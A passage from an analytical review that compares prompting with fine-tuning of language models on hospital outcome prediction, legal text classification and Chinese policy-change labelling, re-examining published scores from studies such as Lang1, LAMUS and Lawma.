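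Practical limits also restricted what the open models could show. The researchers compressed them to fit their computers and cut off every answer at 100 tokens (pieces of words). In early trials, some models reached the cut-off without giving a label until the researchers told them in the prompt to put it first. A model that has to answer before reasoning may do worse on a comparison like this than it would if it could reason first.

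### Predicting what happens after the note

In all three of these tasks, the answer depends on the text given to the model and some rules for reading it. But hospital administrators often need to predict which patients will come back, how long each will stay and which bills an insurer will refuse to pay. The labels for these tasks come from what happened later, and no codebook can provide rules for getting from the note to the outcome.

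Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, built a family of models called Lang1 for this purpose. They trained the models from scratch on web text and 80 billion tokens of records from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. They then set five tasks as multiple-choice questions about a single note:

- whether the patient returns within 30 days of discharge
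- whether the patient dies in hospital
- how long the stay lasts
- how heavy the patient's burden of chronic illness is, on a standard scale
- whether the insurer refuses the claim

Because the researchers had trained the models themselves, they could test them at many points during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model only learns to predict the next token. Accuracy on two reading comprehension tests, one in general science and one in biomedicine, rose as pretraining progressed, but zero-shot AUROC on the hospital tasks stayed close to or below 0.5 throughout.

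Perhaps the models simply didn't understand that they were supposed to answer a question. Jiang and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning them on a general collection of requests and replies, which teaches a model to follow instructions but contains nothing about hospital outcomes. The hospital scores did not improve. Fine-tuning on the tasks themselves did raise them, and the smaller Lang1 then beat far larger models:

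| Model | Mean AUROC | Lowest and highest of the five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.595 | 0.494–0.698 |
| DeepSeek R1 (671B), zero-shot | 0.725 | 0.604–0.942 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.724 | 0.644–0.788 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 0.805 | 0.704–0.915 |
| Lang1-1B, fine-tuned | 0.852 | 0.767–0.959 |

This is the best evidence for a missing capability among the clinical studies, mainly because learning the task requires comparing many discharge notes with what happened to the patients afterwards. A note can describe a patient's heart failure, living situation and medicines, but not whether the patient came back. Each of these facts raises or lowers the risk of readmission a little, and only the comparison shows by how much. Ordinary text rarely contains it. Even in the hospital's own records, a model like Lang1-1B would seldom see a discharge note and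 the next admission together, because it reads at most 2,048 tokens at a time. There is therefore little reason to think that the model had already learned the link and only needed a better prompt.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the labels contributed. They fine-tuned models to predict readmission, using between 100 and 362,259 labelled discharge notes. With all the notes, pretrained models beat a network that started from random weights by only 4.7 points of AUROC, so at that scale the labels supplied most of the ability. Pretraining on hospital notes mattered far more when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled notes, Lang1-1B was 17.9 points ahead of a similar model whose medical pretraining text came from published papers.

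### Reasons to doubt that the capability was wholly absent

The chronic illness task is one of two results that fit less well with a missing capability. It uses the Charlson index, which assigns published point values to conditions such as diabetes or heart failure, and the patient's admission note usually lists these conditions. The task is therefore largely reading and adding, yet the untrained Lang1 models did no better on it than on the tasks that require real prediction. Some of their failure must have a cause other than not having learned how notes relate to outcomes. They may not have known the index, or may have been unable to use the multiple-choice format on a long clinical note.

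The other is transfer between tasks. Fine-tuning Lang1-1B on readmission alone raised its scores on the other four tasks, although it had seen no labels for them. The model may have learned to judge how ill a patient is, which helps with all five tasks, or it may have learned only how to answer questions of this form, in which case the training brought out knowledge it already had. Jiang and colleagues describe the training both as building a new skill and as activating a capability, and their results don't show which is right. Training the model on the same notes, but with multiple-choice questions unrelated to outcomes, such as which ward the patient was on, would help to separate the two explanations.

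DeepSeek R1, one of the larger models, had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.71 on the four tasks other than mortality, which is poor but better than chance. On mortality it reached 0.942, less than two points below the fine-tuned Lang1-1B. Jiang and colleagues suggest that medical papers and case reports describe the signs that someone is dying, so a model can learn that link from general text. It has no comparable source for learning which claims a New York insurer refused in 2021. Having written descriptions of what leads to an outcome matters more than whether the outcome lies in the future.

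### Would examples in the prompt have helped?

In their main text, Jiang and colleagues report zero-shot and fine-tuned results for the hospital tasks, but none with examples in the prompt. The argument that the capability is missing therefore lacks its first premise, that examples failed. The experiment shows that neither plain questions nor general instruction training brought the capability out. A handful of examples would probably not have helped much. About 11% of the patients returned within 30 days, so a prompt with 16 typical notes would include about two from patients who did, far too few to show what distinguishes them. Hundreds or thousands of examples in a long prompt might do better, because the prompt would then start to resemble a training set.

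In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) wrote out the measurements, diagnoses and drugs of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital as text and asked 15 models to predict seven outcomes. On readmission, the models' zero-shot AUROC ranged from 0.43 to 0.52, against 0.73 for logistic regression, a basic statistical method. Adding examples raised the models' AUROC by up to 0.077. Asking DeepSeek R1 to reason step by step raised its score by 0.091, although the instruction adds no information about readmission. No prompting method beat the trained classifiers on any outcome.

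Thirteen of the 15 models scored below 0.5, which is odd because random guessing should produce scores on both sides of 0.5. A likely reason is how the dataset defines readmission. About 27% of these patients died in hospital and so couldn't be readmitted, which apparently means they are labelled "no". A model that takes "high risk" to mean "very ill" would rank these patients highest. If it did so for all of them and ranked the survivors reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.70, its overall AUROC would still be only 0.48.

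Studies set up the readmission task differently. The prompts in *ClinicRealm* (2024) define readmission to include death within 30 days of discharge, and Jiang and colleagues left out notes from palliative care. Even outcome labels therefore depend on conventions, and part of a near-chance score on readmission may come from a convention that the prompt didn't mention. AUROCs scattered around 0.5 would be better evidence of ignorance than AUROCs consistently below it. In the first version of their paper, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a zero-shot range of 0.366 to 0.717 for the tasks other than mortality. Reversing the lowest-scoring ranking would give an AUROC of 0.634.

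Low accuracy can also hide a usable ranking of patients. *ReMedi* (2026) describes prompted models as guessing almost at random on mortality, readmission and length of stay. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted mortality directly, it gave the positive answer for more than 99% of both the patients who died and those who survived, so its accuracy was 49.3% however well it could have ranked them. When it reasoned first, accuracy rose to 68.0%. On readmission, reasoning lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 50.3%, because the model then predicted that nearly everyone would return. Neither 49.3% nor 50.3% is much evidence of how well the model could tell the patients apart.

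### When newer models predict without training

The leading models Jiang and colleagues prompted, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, date from 2024 and early 2025, but the gap on readmission and length of stay has not closed since. *GLoC-EHR* (October 2026) still found zero-shot language models far below every trained model on mortality, long stays and readmission, and step-by-step reasoning lowered their AUROC further. Predicting diabetes from earlier records also seems hard. GPT-4o's AUROC was about 0.58 in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025).

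The best counter-evidence comes from predictions about the next few days of a hospital stay. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, cut the notes from each stay at a random point. A model read the earlier notes and wrote questions about what might follow, such as whether the patient would need a ventilator or a blood transfusion, and the later notes supplied the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 6,400 of these questions and tested it on 500 others:

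| Model | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 24.8%, the share of "yes" in training | 0.5 | 0.200 |
| gpt-oss-120b, zero-shot | 0.699 | 0.199 |
| gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned | 0.799 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 0.795 | 0.146 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). By that measure, the untrained gpt-oss-120b was no better than a program that predicts 24.8% for every patient, even though its AUROC shows that it ranked patients fairly well. Part of the gain from training therefore came from setting probabilities at more accurate levels, and the rest came from ranking patients better.

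GPT-5, with no training on the task, did as well as the fine-tuned model, so predicting an event doesn't always require labelled outcomes. But answering these questions depends more on reading comprehension than predicting readmission does. A note may record that a patient is struggling to breathe despite extra oxygen and that the doctors are worried, and medical textbooks describe what usually comes next. The questions also came from the notes, so they tended to concern possibilities that the staff had already raised.

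Some tasks that look like prediction may not require it. One of the *ClinicRealm* prompts asks how likely a patient is to die during the current hospital stay, and gives the model the discharge summary. A summary written after a death normally records it, so unless the researchers removed such passages, the model only has to read them. A high zero-shot score there would be evidence of reading comprehension, which Lang1 acquired during pretraining, but would not show whether the model can forecast.

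## Legal texts, where examples often fail to help

In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues never gave their hospital models labelled examples in the prompt. Researchers who classify legal texts have often done so, and the examples have often lowered the score. These drops are very weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, though they might seem stronger evidence than examples that merely fail to help. Examples can lower a score for several reasons unrelated to whether the model can do the task.

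### Sentences from Texas criminal cases

In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) asked language models to sort sentences from Texas criminal cases by their role in the court's argument: fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or other. The zero-shot prompt defined each role in one line. Of the 647 test sentences, 401 were facts, so a program that always answered "fact" would be right 62% of the time.

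The researchers concentrated on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, and SaulLM-54B, a larger model trained on legal texts. They ran Llama with two prompt templates. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Examples | Llama 3 8B, original template | Llama 3 8B, standardised template | SaulLM-54B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.4 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| 1 | 47.8 | – | 54.4 |
| 3 | 49.6 | – | 66.3 |
| 4 | 52.9 | – | 59.5 |
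| 5 | 50.5 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 10 | – | 66.2 | – |
| 20 | – | 64.9 | – |
| 40 | – | 65.5 | – |
| 60 | – | 60.4 | – |
| 80 | – | 59.0 | – |
| 100 | – | 53.9 | – |

Wang and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompts should be avoided for legal sentences. But Llama's scores on the original and standardised templates differed by 14.5 points with five examples and by less than 2 points with none. The five-example gap is also larger than Llama's drop from 0 to 100 examples on the standardised template. So most of the early harm seems to come from how the original template presented the examples. On the standardised template, up to 40 examples made little difference, and a clear decline began only at 60. SaulLM-54B did about as well with five examples as with none, although its score was 13 points lower with a single example.

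The researchers blame the decline on a mismatch between their examples, which were generic legal sentences, and the language of Texas criminal courts. They didn't test this explanation with Texas examples. The mix of labels may also have contributed. The examples came in groups of five, one per category, so only about a fifth were facts, compared with 62% of the test sentences. If Llama followed that mix, it would label fewer sentences as facts and lose accuracy, even if it got better at recognising the rarer categories. Macro-F1 could reveal such an improvement, but the paper reports only accuracy for these prompts.

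Groups of five also leave out one of the six categories, presumably "other", but that can't explain the decline, because Llama never labelled any of the 35 "other" sentences correctly, even with no examples in the prompt. At every prompt length, the published accuracies with and without those sentences imply the same number of correct answers. With no examples the number is 435 either way, and with 100 examples it is 349 either way.

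A different prompt, which required a short justification and a confidence score with each label, raised Llama's accuracy to 75.9%, about ten points above zero-shot. As printed, this prompt contains no examples or role definitions, so it gave the model no new information about the categories. The label also comes before the justification, so the gain may not come from reasoning. Whatever the cause, at least ten points of the zero-shot shortfall came from poor elicitation.

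Fine-tuning on 2,585 labelled sentences raised Llama's accuracy to 85.3%. That figure comes from the best of 36 training set-ups, which the researchers apparently compared on the test sentences, so it may be slightly too high. Before that search, the fine-tuned model scored 80.4%. LegalBERT, a text classifier with only 110 million weights, reached 81.3% after training on the task.

Training probably taught a labelling convention, among other things. The annotators' guidelines class a sentence as "rule" if it mentions a law, even if it goes on to apply that law to the case. But the prompt defined "analysis" as "application of law to fact", so a model that followed it would mislabel such sentences, and generic examples would not necessarily correct the error.

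### A task the models had almost mastered

Llama's zero-shot score on the Texas sentences was only a few points above always answering "fact", so it's hard to tell how much ability the examples could have disrupted. Ovcharov (2026), in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, provides a clearer case. Seven models read 273 Ukrainian court decisions and identified the type of case (civil, criminal, commercial or administrative) and its outcome. The few-shot prompts added three labelled examples. Accuracy in percent was:

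| Model | Case type, zero-shot | Case type, few-shot | Outcome, zero-shot | Outcome, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.9 | 92.7 | 91.2 | 91.9 |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 98.9 | 94.5 | 96.0 | 83.2 |
| Nova Pro | 98.2 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.4 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 67.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.2 | 95.2 | 86.8 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5 | 96.0 | 89.7 | 81.0 |

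Examples lowered accuracy on case type for four of the seven models. Llama 4 Maverick made 3 errors without examples and 20 with them. It could already tell the types apart, so the examples must have interfered with that ability. Three examples can't cover all four types, which may explain some of the new errors.

The losses on outcomes were larger, although the models had the full text of each decision, including the ruling. A program that always answered "granted" would have been right in 84% of the cases, and three of the models did worse than that when given examples.

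Ovcharov tested whether the examples had biased the models towards the rarer outcomes, from which they were drawn, by giving two of the models four examples labelled "granted" and one labelled "denied", close to the true mix. Nemotron's accuracy was then 80.2% and Qwen3 235B's was 67.4%, no better than before. A simple pull towards the examples' labels is therefore an unlikely explanation, because even a model that always answered "granted" would have scored 84%.

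Ovcharov concludes, on weak evidence, that Ukrainian itself is responsible, because its words take so many forms that a few examples mislead the model. The study doesn't compare Ukrainian with another language, and Qwen3 32B, which breaks Ukrainian text into tokens in the same way as Qwen3 235B, gained 2.9 points on outcomes. Switching the instructions to English raised Qwen3 235B's few-shot accuracy from 49.1% to 60.1%, but longer Ukrainian instructions also raised it. The 49.1% figure is also puzzling, because the main results give 67.8% for what seems to be the same prompt. A breakdown of the wrong answers might show whether the model misread the rulings or gave answers in an unexpected form.

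### How examples lower a score

Examples can do harm by covering only some of the labels. Chalkidis (2023), in *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon*, tested GPT-3.5 on LexGLUE, a set of seven legal classification tasks. Three had texts short enough to fit eight examples in the prompt. The table gives micro-F1 in percent, a version of F1 that pools the decisions on all categories, so common categories count for more:

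| Task | Categories | Zero-shot | Eight examples | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair clauses in terms of service | 9 | 41.4 | 64.7 | 96.0 |
| Types of contract provision | 100 | 70.1 | 62.1 | 88.2 |
| Subjects of EU laws | 100 | 32.5 | 24.8 | 72.1 |

Examples helped only on the task that had about as many examples as categories. Chalkidis suggests that on the other two tasks the model favoured the few labels it had seen in the examples, although the prompt listed all the options. Liu's models showed a stronger form of this, almost never answering "dog" when every example said "cat". But Chalkidis didn't count how often GPT-3.5 gave each label, and the three tasks differ in more than their number of categories.

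A model can also come to strongly favour one label when the examples cover all of them. Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, asked models to label paragraphs by how judges interpret statutes. "Formal" reasoning applies the words of a law like a mechanical rule, "grand" reasoning considers its social and political consequences, and "none" covers everything else. Given definitions, FLAN-T5, a fairly small model, found 77% of the grand paragraphs and 28% of the formal ones. Given one example of each class, it found 10% of the grand paragraphs and 90% of the formal ones. It had switched from overusing one label to overusing another, possibly because the formal example came first in the prompt. Only 12% of its "formal" answers were right, which is also the share of formal paragraphs in the data, so it had not learned to recognise formal reasoning.

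Long prompts may overload small models. Each example adds text that resembles the item to be judged, and the model has to keep track of the instructions, the examples and the new item. This would fit Llama's decline after 40 examples on the Texas sentences. In the main comparison on those sentences, two legal models with 7 billion weights lost 28 and 30 points when the researchers added examples, while SaulLM-54B lost less than 3. But size can't be the whole explanation, since on the Ukrainian outcomes Qwen3 235B lost 26 points and the much smaller Qwen3 32B improved.

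Some low scores reflect only how the researchers extracted labels from the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.41% on the Texas sentences with every kind of prompt, and Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to problems extracting its labels. Exactly 5.41% of the sentences in the test set are "other". The scoring program probably recorded "other" whenever it couldn't find a label, so this score doesn't measure whether Gemini can recognise a fact.

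### Why a lower score is weak evidence of a missing capability

A drop in score is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if drops are more common among models that lack it than among models that have it. The Ukrainian results give little reason to expect this, because all four models that got worse at identifying case types with examples had been right more than 95% of the time without them.

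A model that lacks the capability already scores close to what it would get by guessing or always giving the most common answer, so examples can lower its score further mainly by changing how often it gives each answer. A large fall from a high score is therefore a sign that the model had an ability that the examples disrupted. The fall on the Texas sentences is harder to interpret because Llama started so close to the majority baseline.

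Qwen3 235B was right about Ukrainian court outcomes 94% of the time with plain instructions. Its accuracy fell when three examples were added to the prompt, but removing them is enough to restore it, which doesn't fit the claim that the model needs training to gain the ability. The ability might still not qualify as a capability under *The Master Key Hypothesis*, which requires a capability to survive small changes of wording. This fragility matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

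The failure of examples to help would be more informative if the examples covered every category and came from the same kind of text as the test items, and if the model still gave valid answers after seeing them. The researchers would also need to show that written rules and time to reason didn't help. None of these legal studies meets all these conditions.

### GPT-4 with the annotators' instructions

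In 2023, two groups gave GPT-4 the instructions that human annotators had used and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Thalken and colleagues were pessimistic. Four law students had labelled 2,748 paragraphs from Supreme Court opinions as formal, grand or none, and after weeks of practice their agreement reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63. GPT-4 had a macro-F1 of 0.22 when given the codebook's definitions and 0.45 when given one example per class instead. LegalBERT reached 0.70 after training on three-quarters of the paragraphs.

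Examples seem to have doubled GPT-4's score, but the figures for the separate classes contradict this:

| GPT-4's prompt | F1, grand | F1, formal | F1, none | Average of the three | Published macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Examples | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The paper doesn't explain the difference. A likely cause is that GPT-4 occasionally gave answers other than the three labels, and the scoring program counted each one as an extra category with an F1 of 0. Dividing the sum of the three scores by about six instead of three gives 0.22. If so, the examples did little more than show GPT-4 the answer format, and the real gap between GPT-4 and LegalBERT was about 0.24, half the gap in the published scores.

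That remaining gap could reflect a missing capability, but GPT-4's most common error points at least partly to a convention. GPT-4 recognised only 42% of the paragraphs the students had marked "none", a class that included passages interpreting something other than a statute. When the prompt asked it to follow steps based on the students' decision chart, it recognised 76% of them. But the same prompt cut the share of grand paragraphs it found from 51% to 17%, so it didn't simply make GPT-4 better at the task.

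Savelka, Ashley and colleagues (2023), in *Can GPT-4 Support Analysis of Textual Data*, were more optimistic. They asked GPT-4 to grade how useful sentences from court opinions were for explaining a phrase in a statute, such as "digital musical recording", on a four-point scale from "no value" to "high value". Given several pages of annotation guidelines, GPT-4 agreed with the final labels about as well as the better law students did, with an alpha of 0.51. The students' alphas ranged from 0.1 to 0.6, and two legal scholars reached 0.79 with each other.

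The comparison with students makes GPT-4 look better than it was. It gave the correct grade for 46% of the 256 sentences, while always answering "potential value" would have been right for 62.5%. Part of the problem was the loose definition of "certain value", which covered sentences that supported some conclusion about the phrase, even a "modest or quite vague" one. GPT-4 used this grade too often. When Savelka and colleagues narrowed the definition, accuracy rose to 55%. They had found the flaw by studying GPT-4's errors on the same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

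The required answer format mattered even more. With the original guidelines, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 46% to 29% when it had to grade many sentences at once and give a coded explanation for each. The guidelines were the same, so a lack of legal knowledge can't explain the drop.

Small models now do well on some of these tasks without examples. On CaseHOLD, a LexGLUE task, the model chooses among five statements of what an earlier case decided. GPT-3.5 scored 59.3% in 2023, and a fine-tuned LegalBERT had scored 75.3%. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters scored 73% to 83% zero-shot when asked to reason step by step. Each model answered only about 30 questions, too few to rank them against LegalBERT, but the results suggest that much of the gap between GPT-3.5 and LegalBERT was specific to the models of that time.

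### What a few hundred labels add

*Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison between prompting and training, covering 260 tasks. The tasks come from two databases in which researchers had coded decisions of the US Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts. The prompts closely followed the databases' descriptions, so they included many of the conventions. For instance, the question whether a decision overruled an earlier one came with the warning that merely "distinguishing" the earlier case doesn't count.

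| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 59% |
| GPT-4.5, prompted | 76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 78% |
| Lawma 135M, fine-tuned | 77% |
| Lawma 8B, fine-tuned | 87% |

In an earlier version of the study, published in 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reported 62% for GPT-4 and 82% for their own model. The prompted models of early 2025 came closer to their model, although the two versions may have averaged their scores differently.

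The prompts stated many of the rules, so unstated conventions are a less convincing explanation for the prompted models' weak results here than on the Texas sentences. But a model with only 135 million weights nearly matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after training, which suggests that the labels supplied much of what the tasks required. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that a few hundred labels were usually enough for a fine-tuned model to beat the commercial ones. On Harding and Sharadin's view, needing so little training would be indirect evidence that the model already had much of the ability.

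Training on other tasks supports the same conclusion. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on the appeals court tasks, its accuracy on the Supreme Court tasks rose by 18.8 points. The training data included no labels for the Supreme Court tasks, so the model can't have learned their answers by imitation. It may have become better at finding the relevant passage in a long opinion and answering a multiple-choice question about it, which would be elicitation. However, the two databases include some similar questions, such as whether a decision was liberal or conservative, so the model may also have learned coding rules they share.

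Labels can also reveal information that a model has but doesn't use when it answers. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, asked whether passages from French judgments applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. They measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. SaulLM-7B, a legal model, answered "yes" 95% of the time and scored 0.03. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states, without changing the model's weights, and the classifier scored 0.47.

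The difference between 0.03 and 0.47 overstates what SaulLM-7B already knew, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.41 with the same labels. Floro and colleagues also added similar labelled cases to the prompts of the three models that had done best without examples, but the largest gain was only 0.02.

The task was unusually hard by design, because every test pair was one that OpenAI's o3 had judged to be a real application of the article, and the experts rejected more than half of them. The two experts who labelled every pair also often disagreed with each other (their kappa was only 0.33), and a third settled the disputes. The published counts imply that one of the first two agreed with the final labels on only about 75% of the pairs. The researchers' best combination of trained classifiers did about as well as that expert, at 77%, while the best prompted models reached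 only 63% to 65%. Part of the prompted models' shortfall may come from how the researchers chose the pairs, because models that reason like o3 would tend to repeat its mistakes.

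## Judging how government policy changes

On many of the legal tasks, a small model trained on labels beat much larger models that were only prompted. Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, found the same pattern on the harder task of judging how a later government directive changes an earlier one. They conclude that prompt engineering alone doesn't solve the task, but training on expert labels brings a model to the level of human experts.

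Judging how a policy has changed is hard because governments don't always announce what they are changing. China introduced its Zero-COVID rules in 2020 as epidemic control and lifted them in 2022 in terms of economic growth and social stability, so the document introducing the rules and the one lifting them have few words in common.

### An exemption for a steel mill

The benchmark consists of 1,000 pairs of Chinese directives. One pair begins with a 2007 notice from authorities in Guangdong province on charging some steel producers more for electricity than others. In the 2011 directive, the same agencies approve ending this differential pricing for Wenrong Steel Mill in Zijin County and several other enterprises.

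An annotator first decides whether the two directives belong to the same policy domain, meaning the same programme, regime or initiative. These two do, because the second changes how the first applies. The annotator then decides what the later directive does to the earlier policy. Here the label is "restriction", because the pricing policy loses some of its coverage but still applies to everyone else. It is not a reversal, although the word "cessation" in the later directive's title suggests one.

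A newcomer might well disagree, since the decision frees the mill from a burden. The codebook uses "restriction" for relaxed obligations and "expansion" for stricter ones, so a directive that tightened limits on factory smoke would be an expansion. The zero-shot prompt that GPT-5 received explained none of this:

| Label | Pairs | What the codebook includes | What the prompt said |
|---|---|---|---|
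| Consistency | 255 | Renewals and reissues without material change | Same topic, no material change |
| Expansion | 171 | Wider coverage, more obligations, stricter requirements | Same topic, B broadens A |
| Restriction | 176 | Narrower coverage, relaxed obligations, lower stringency | Same topic, B narrows A |
| Reversal | 127 | Repeal or material reversal | Same topic, B reverses A |
| Irrelevant | 271 | A different policy domain, even on a similar topic | Different topics |

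The last row can also mislead a model. Jilin City's 1993 rules on piped gas and Benxi City's 2013 rules on gas cover the same topic, so a model that followed the prompt would call the two directives related. The annotators labelled the pair irrelevant because each city regulates its own supply.

### Five titles against 804 pairs

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, on about four-fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every pair. They also repeated the training with smaller sets of labels:

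| Model | Labelled pairs | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 0 | 0.256 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 5 | 0.279 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 0 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 50 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 100 | 0.361 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 200 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 400 | 0.460 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 804 | 0.524 |
| Two experts with each other | – | 0.527 |

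The few-shot prompt had one example per label, while the training run had about 160 times as many. Each example in the prompt contained only shortened titles and a label, whereas the fine-tuned model was trained on up to 1,500 characters of each directive, the same amount every model was given in the test. Five such examples can't show where a category ends, so the fact that they didn't help much is weak evidence about what GPT-5 can do.

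Even the small rise in kappa from 0.256 to 0.279 may not come from the examples, because the few-shot prompt also stated that roughly 73% of the pairs share a topic. With the same prompt, kappa fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 0.265 to 0.259) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 0.273 to 0.249). The researchers report no few-shot score for the model they fine-tuned, so the few-shot and fine-tuned results differ in the model used as well as the number of labels.

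With 50 labelled pairs, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B did slightly worse than Qwen3-32B with none. Each doubling of the number of pairs after that raised kappa by 0.04 to 0.07, with no sign of levelling off. Most of the gap between GPT-5 and the fine-tuned model therefore appeared with more labelled pairs than anyone tried putting in a prompt. Fifty pairs total at most 150,000 characters, which would fit in a prompt for a leading model.

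The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Some prompts asked a single question, which of the five labels applied, while others asked separately about the domain and the change. Switching from two questions to one raised the smaller Qwen3-4B's kappa from 0.107 to 0.250, a larger gain than Qwen3-14B made from its first 50 training labels. Qwen3-14B's zero-shot score of 0.202 apparently comes from a two-question prompt, so a better prompt alone might have produced part of its early gain from training.

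None of the published prompts for policy change contains the full codebook, and they include a command that switches off extended reasoning in the Qwen3 models. "Prompting" in this study therefore means short definitions, five titles and several ways of arranging the question. In political event coding, *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* found that adding explanations and coding rules to the category names raised average macro-F1.

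However, a codebook might not have been enough. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave nine models the official definitions used in datasets of toxic comments, four labelled examples, or both, and also tried automatically chosen examples. Together, these additions corrected only 34.8% of the models' zero-shot errors, and high-confidence errors were especially persistent. Models often already had their own working definition of "toxic", and those whose definition was closer to a dataset's tended to do better on it. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, but the result is a reason not to assume that a written rule would fix GPT-5's errors.

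### When prompts and training get the same labels

A fairer comparison gives the same model the same labels in both forms. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, did this with Google's Gemma 2 models on 23 reasoning tasks that had been hard for language models in 2022, such as matching brackets and working out dates. The table shows the average accuracy of the largest model, with 27 billion weights:

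| Labels available | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.6% | 62.6% | 72.3% |
| About 150 | 64.2% | 72.6% | 81.8% |

Prompting did slightly better than fine-tuning with 30 labels, but with about 150, fine-tuning led by more than eight points because extra examples in the prompt had stopped helping. Fine-tuning the model on prompts that contained examples (third column) worked better than either method alone.

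The lead depends on the task and the model. On 11 ordinary language tasks, the same Gemma model scored 82.5% with up to 20 examples in the prompt and 82.6% after fine-tuning on all 50 to 100 available examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model, scored 76.6% on the reasoning tasks with examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, beating Gemma fine-tuned on the same labels. The prompts had no written instructions, which probably made the examples more important than they would be in an expert task with a codebook.

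In one of the tests in Bornschein and colleagues' study, training looks much more like teaching. The model had to read a string of 20 ones and zeros and keep track of whether a running count was odd or even. Gemma 2 27B got barely 2% of the strings right with 300 examples in the prompt, but 100% after training on about 100. A gap that large, when training uses no more labels than the prompt, is far better evidence that prompting has failed than a comparison between a prompt with five labels and training on 804.

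Earlier work with many-shot prompts also found that fine-tuning needs more labels than prompting before it works well. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuning with putting examples in the prompt, using 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 on five classification datasets. With few labels, examples in the prompt usually beat LoRA, the form of fine-tuning that Chang and colleagues used, which trains only a small number of added weights. On a dataset with 151 kinds of user request, fine-tuning never beat a prompt with the same number of examples. On most of the datasets, full fine-tuning did best once it had far more examples than a prompt could hold.

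Comparisons can also unfairly favour few-shot prompting. Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, asked Mistral 7B to recognise advertisements for drugs, gambling and other illegal goods and services. With 200 examples in the prompt, its F1 was 0.943, close to the 0.952 it reached after training on 4,480 labels. The researchers describe this as using 22 times fewer labels, but the method needed the whole labelled training set because it searched the set for the examples most similar to each new advertisement. In a fairer test with randomly chosen examples, 32 to 64 examples did about as well as training on 280 to 560.

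These results suggest that 50 full pairs in GPT-5's prompt would have helped more than five titles did, but they don't suggest that 804 pairs would have matched training. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) describes earlier work on social science texts in which gains levelled off at about 25 to 50 examples. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of science questions fell from 76% to 73% when the number of examples doubled from 256 to 512. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that performance dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, while results from training kept improving with more data. A plateau like this may reflect how well a model handles a very long prompt rather than what it knows about the subject.

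The number of labels a trained model needs to overtake a prompted one hints at what information the labels add. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, compared a text classifier with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed options without any labelled data. The classifier needed 100 to 250 labels to overtake Jev on hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 on one dataset of user requests. On another dataset of user requests, it didn't clearly overtake Jev even with the full training set. The meaning of a category such as "lost or stolen card" is nearly clear from its name, whereas what counts as hate speech depends heavily on the annotators. On policy change, trained Qwen3-14B overtook the best prompted model at between 50 and 100 labels. This tentatively suggests that the task is more like hate speech, but the studies used different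 models.

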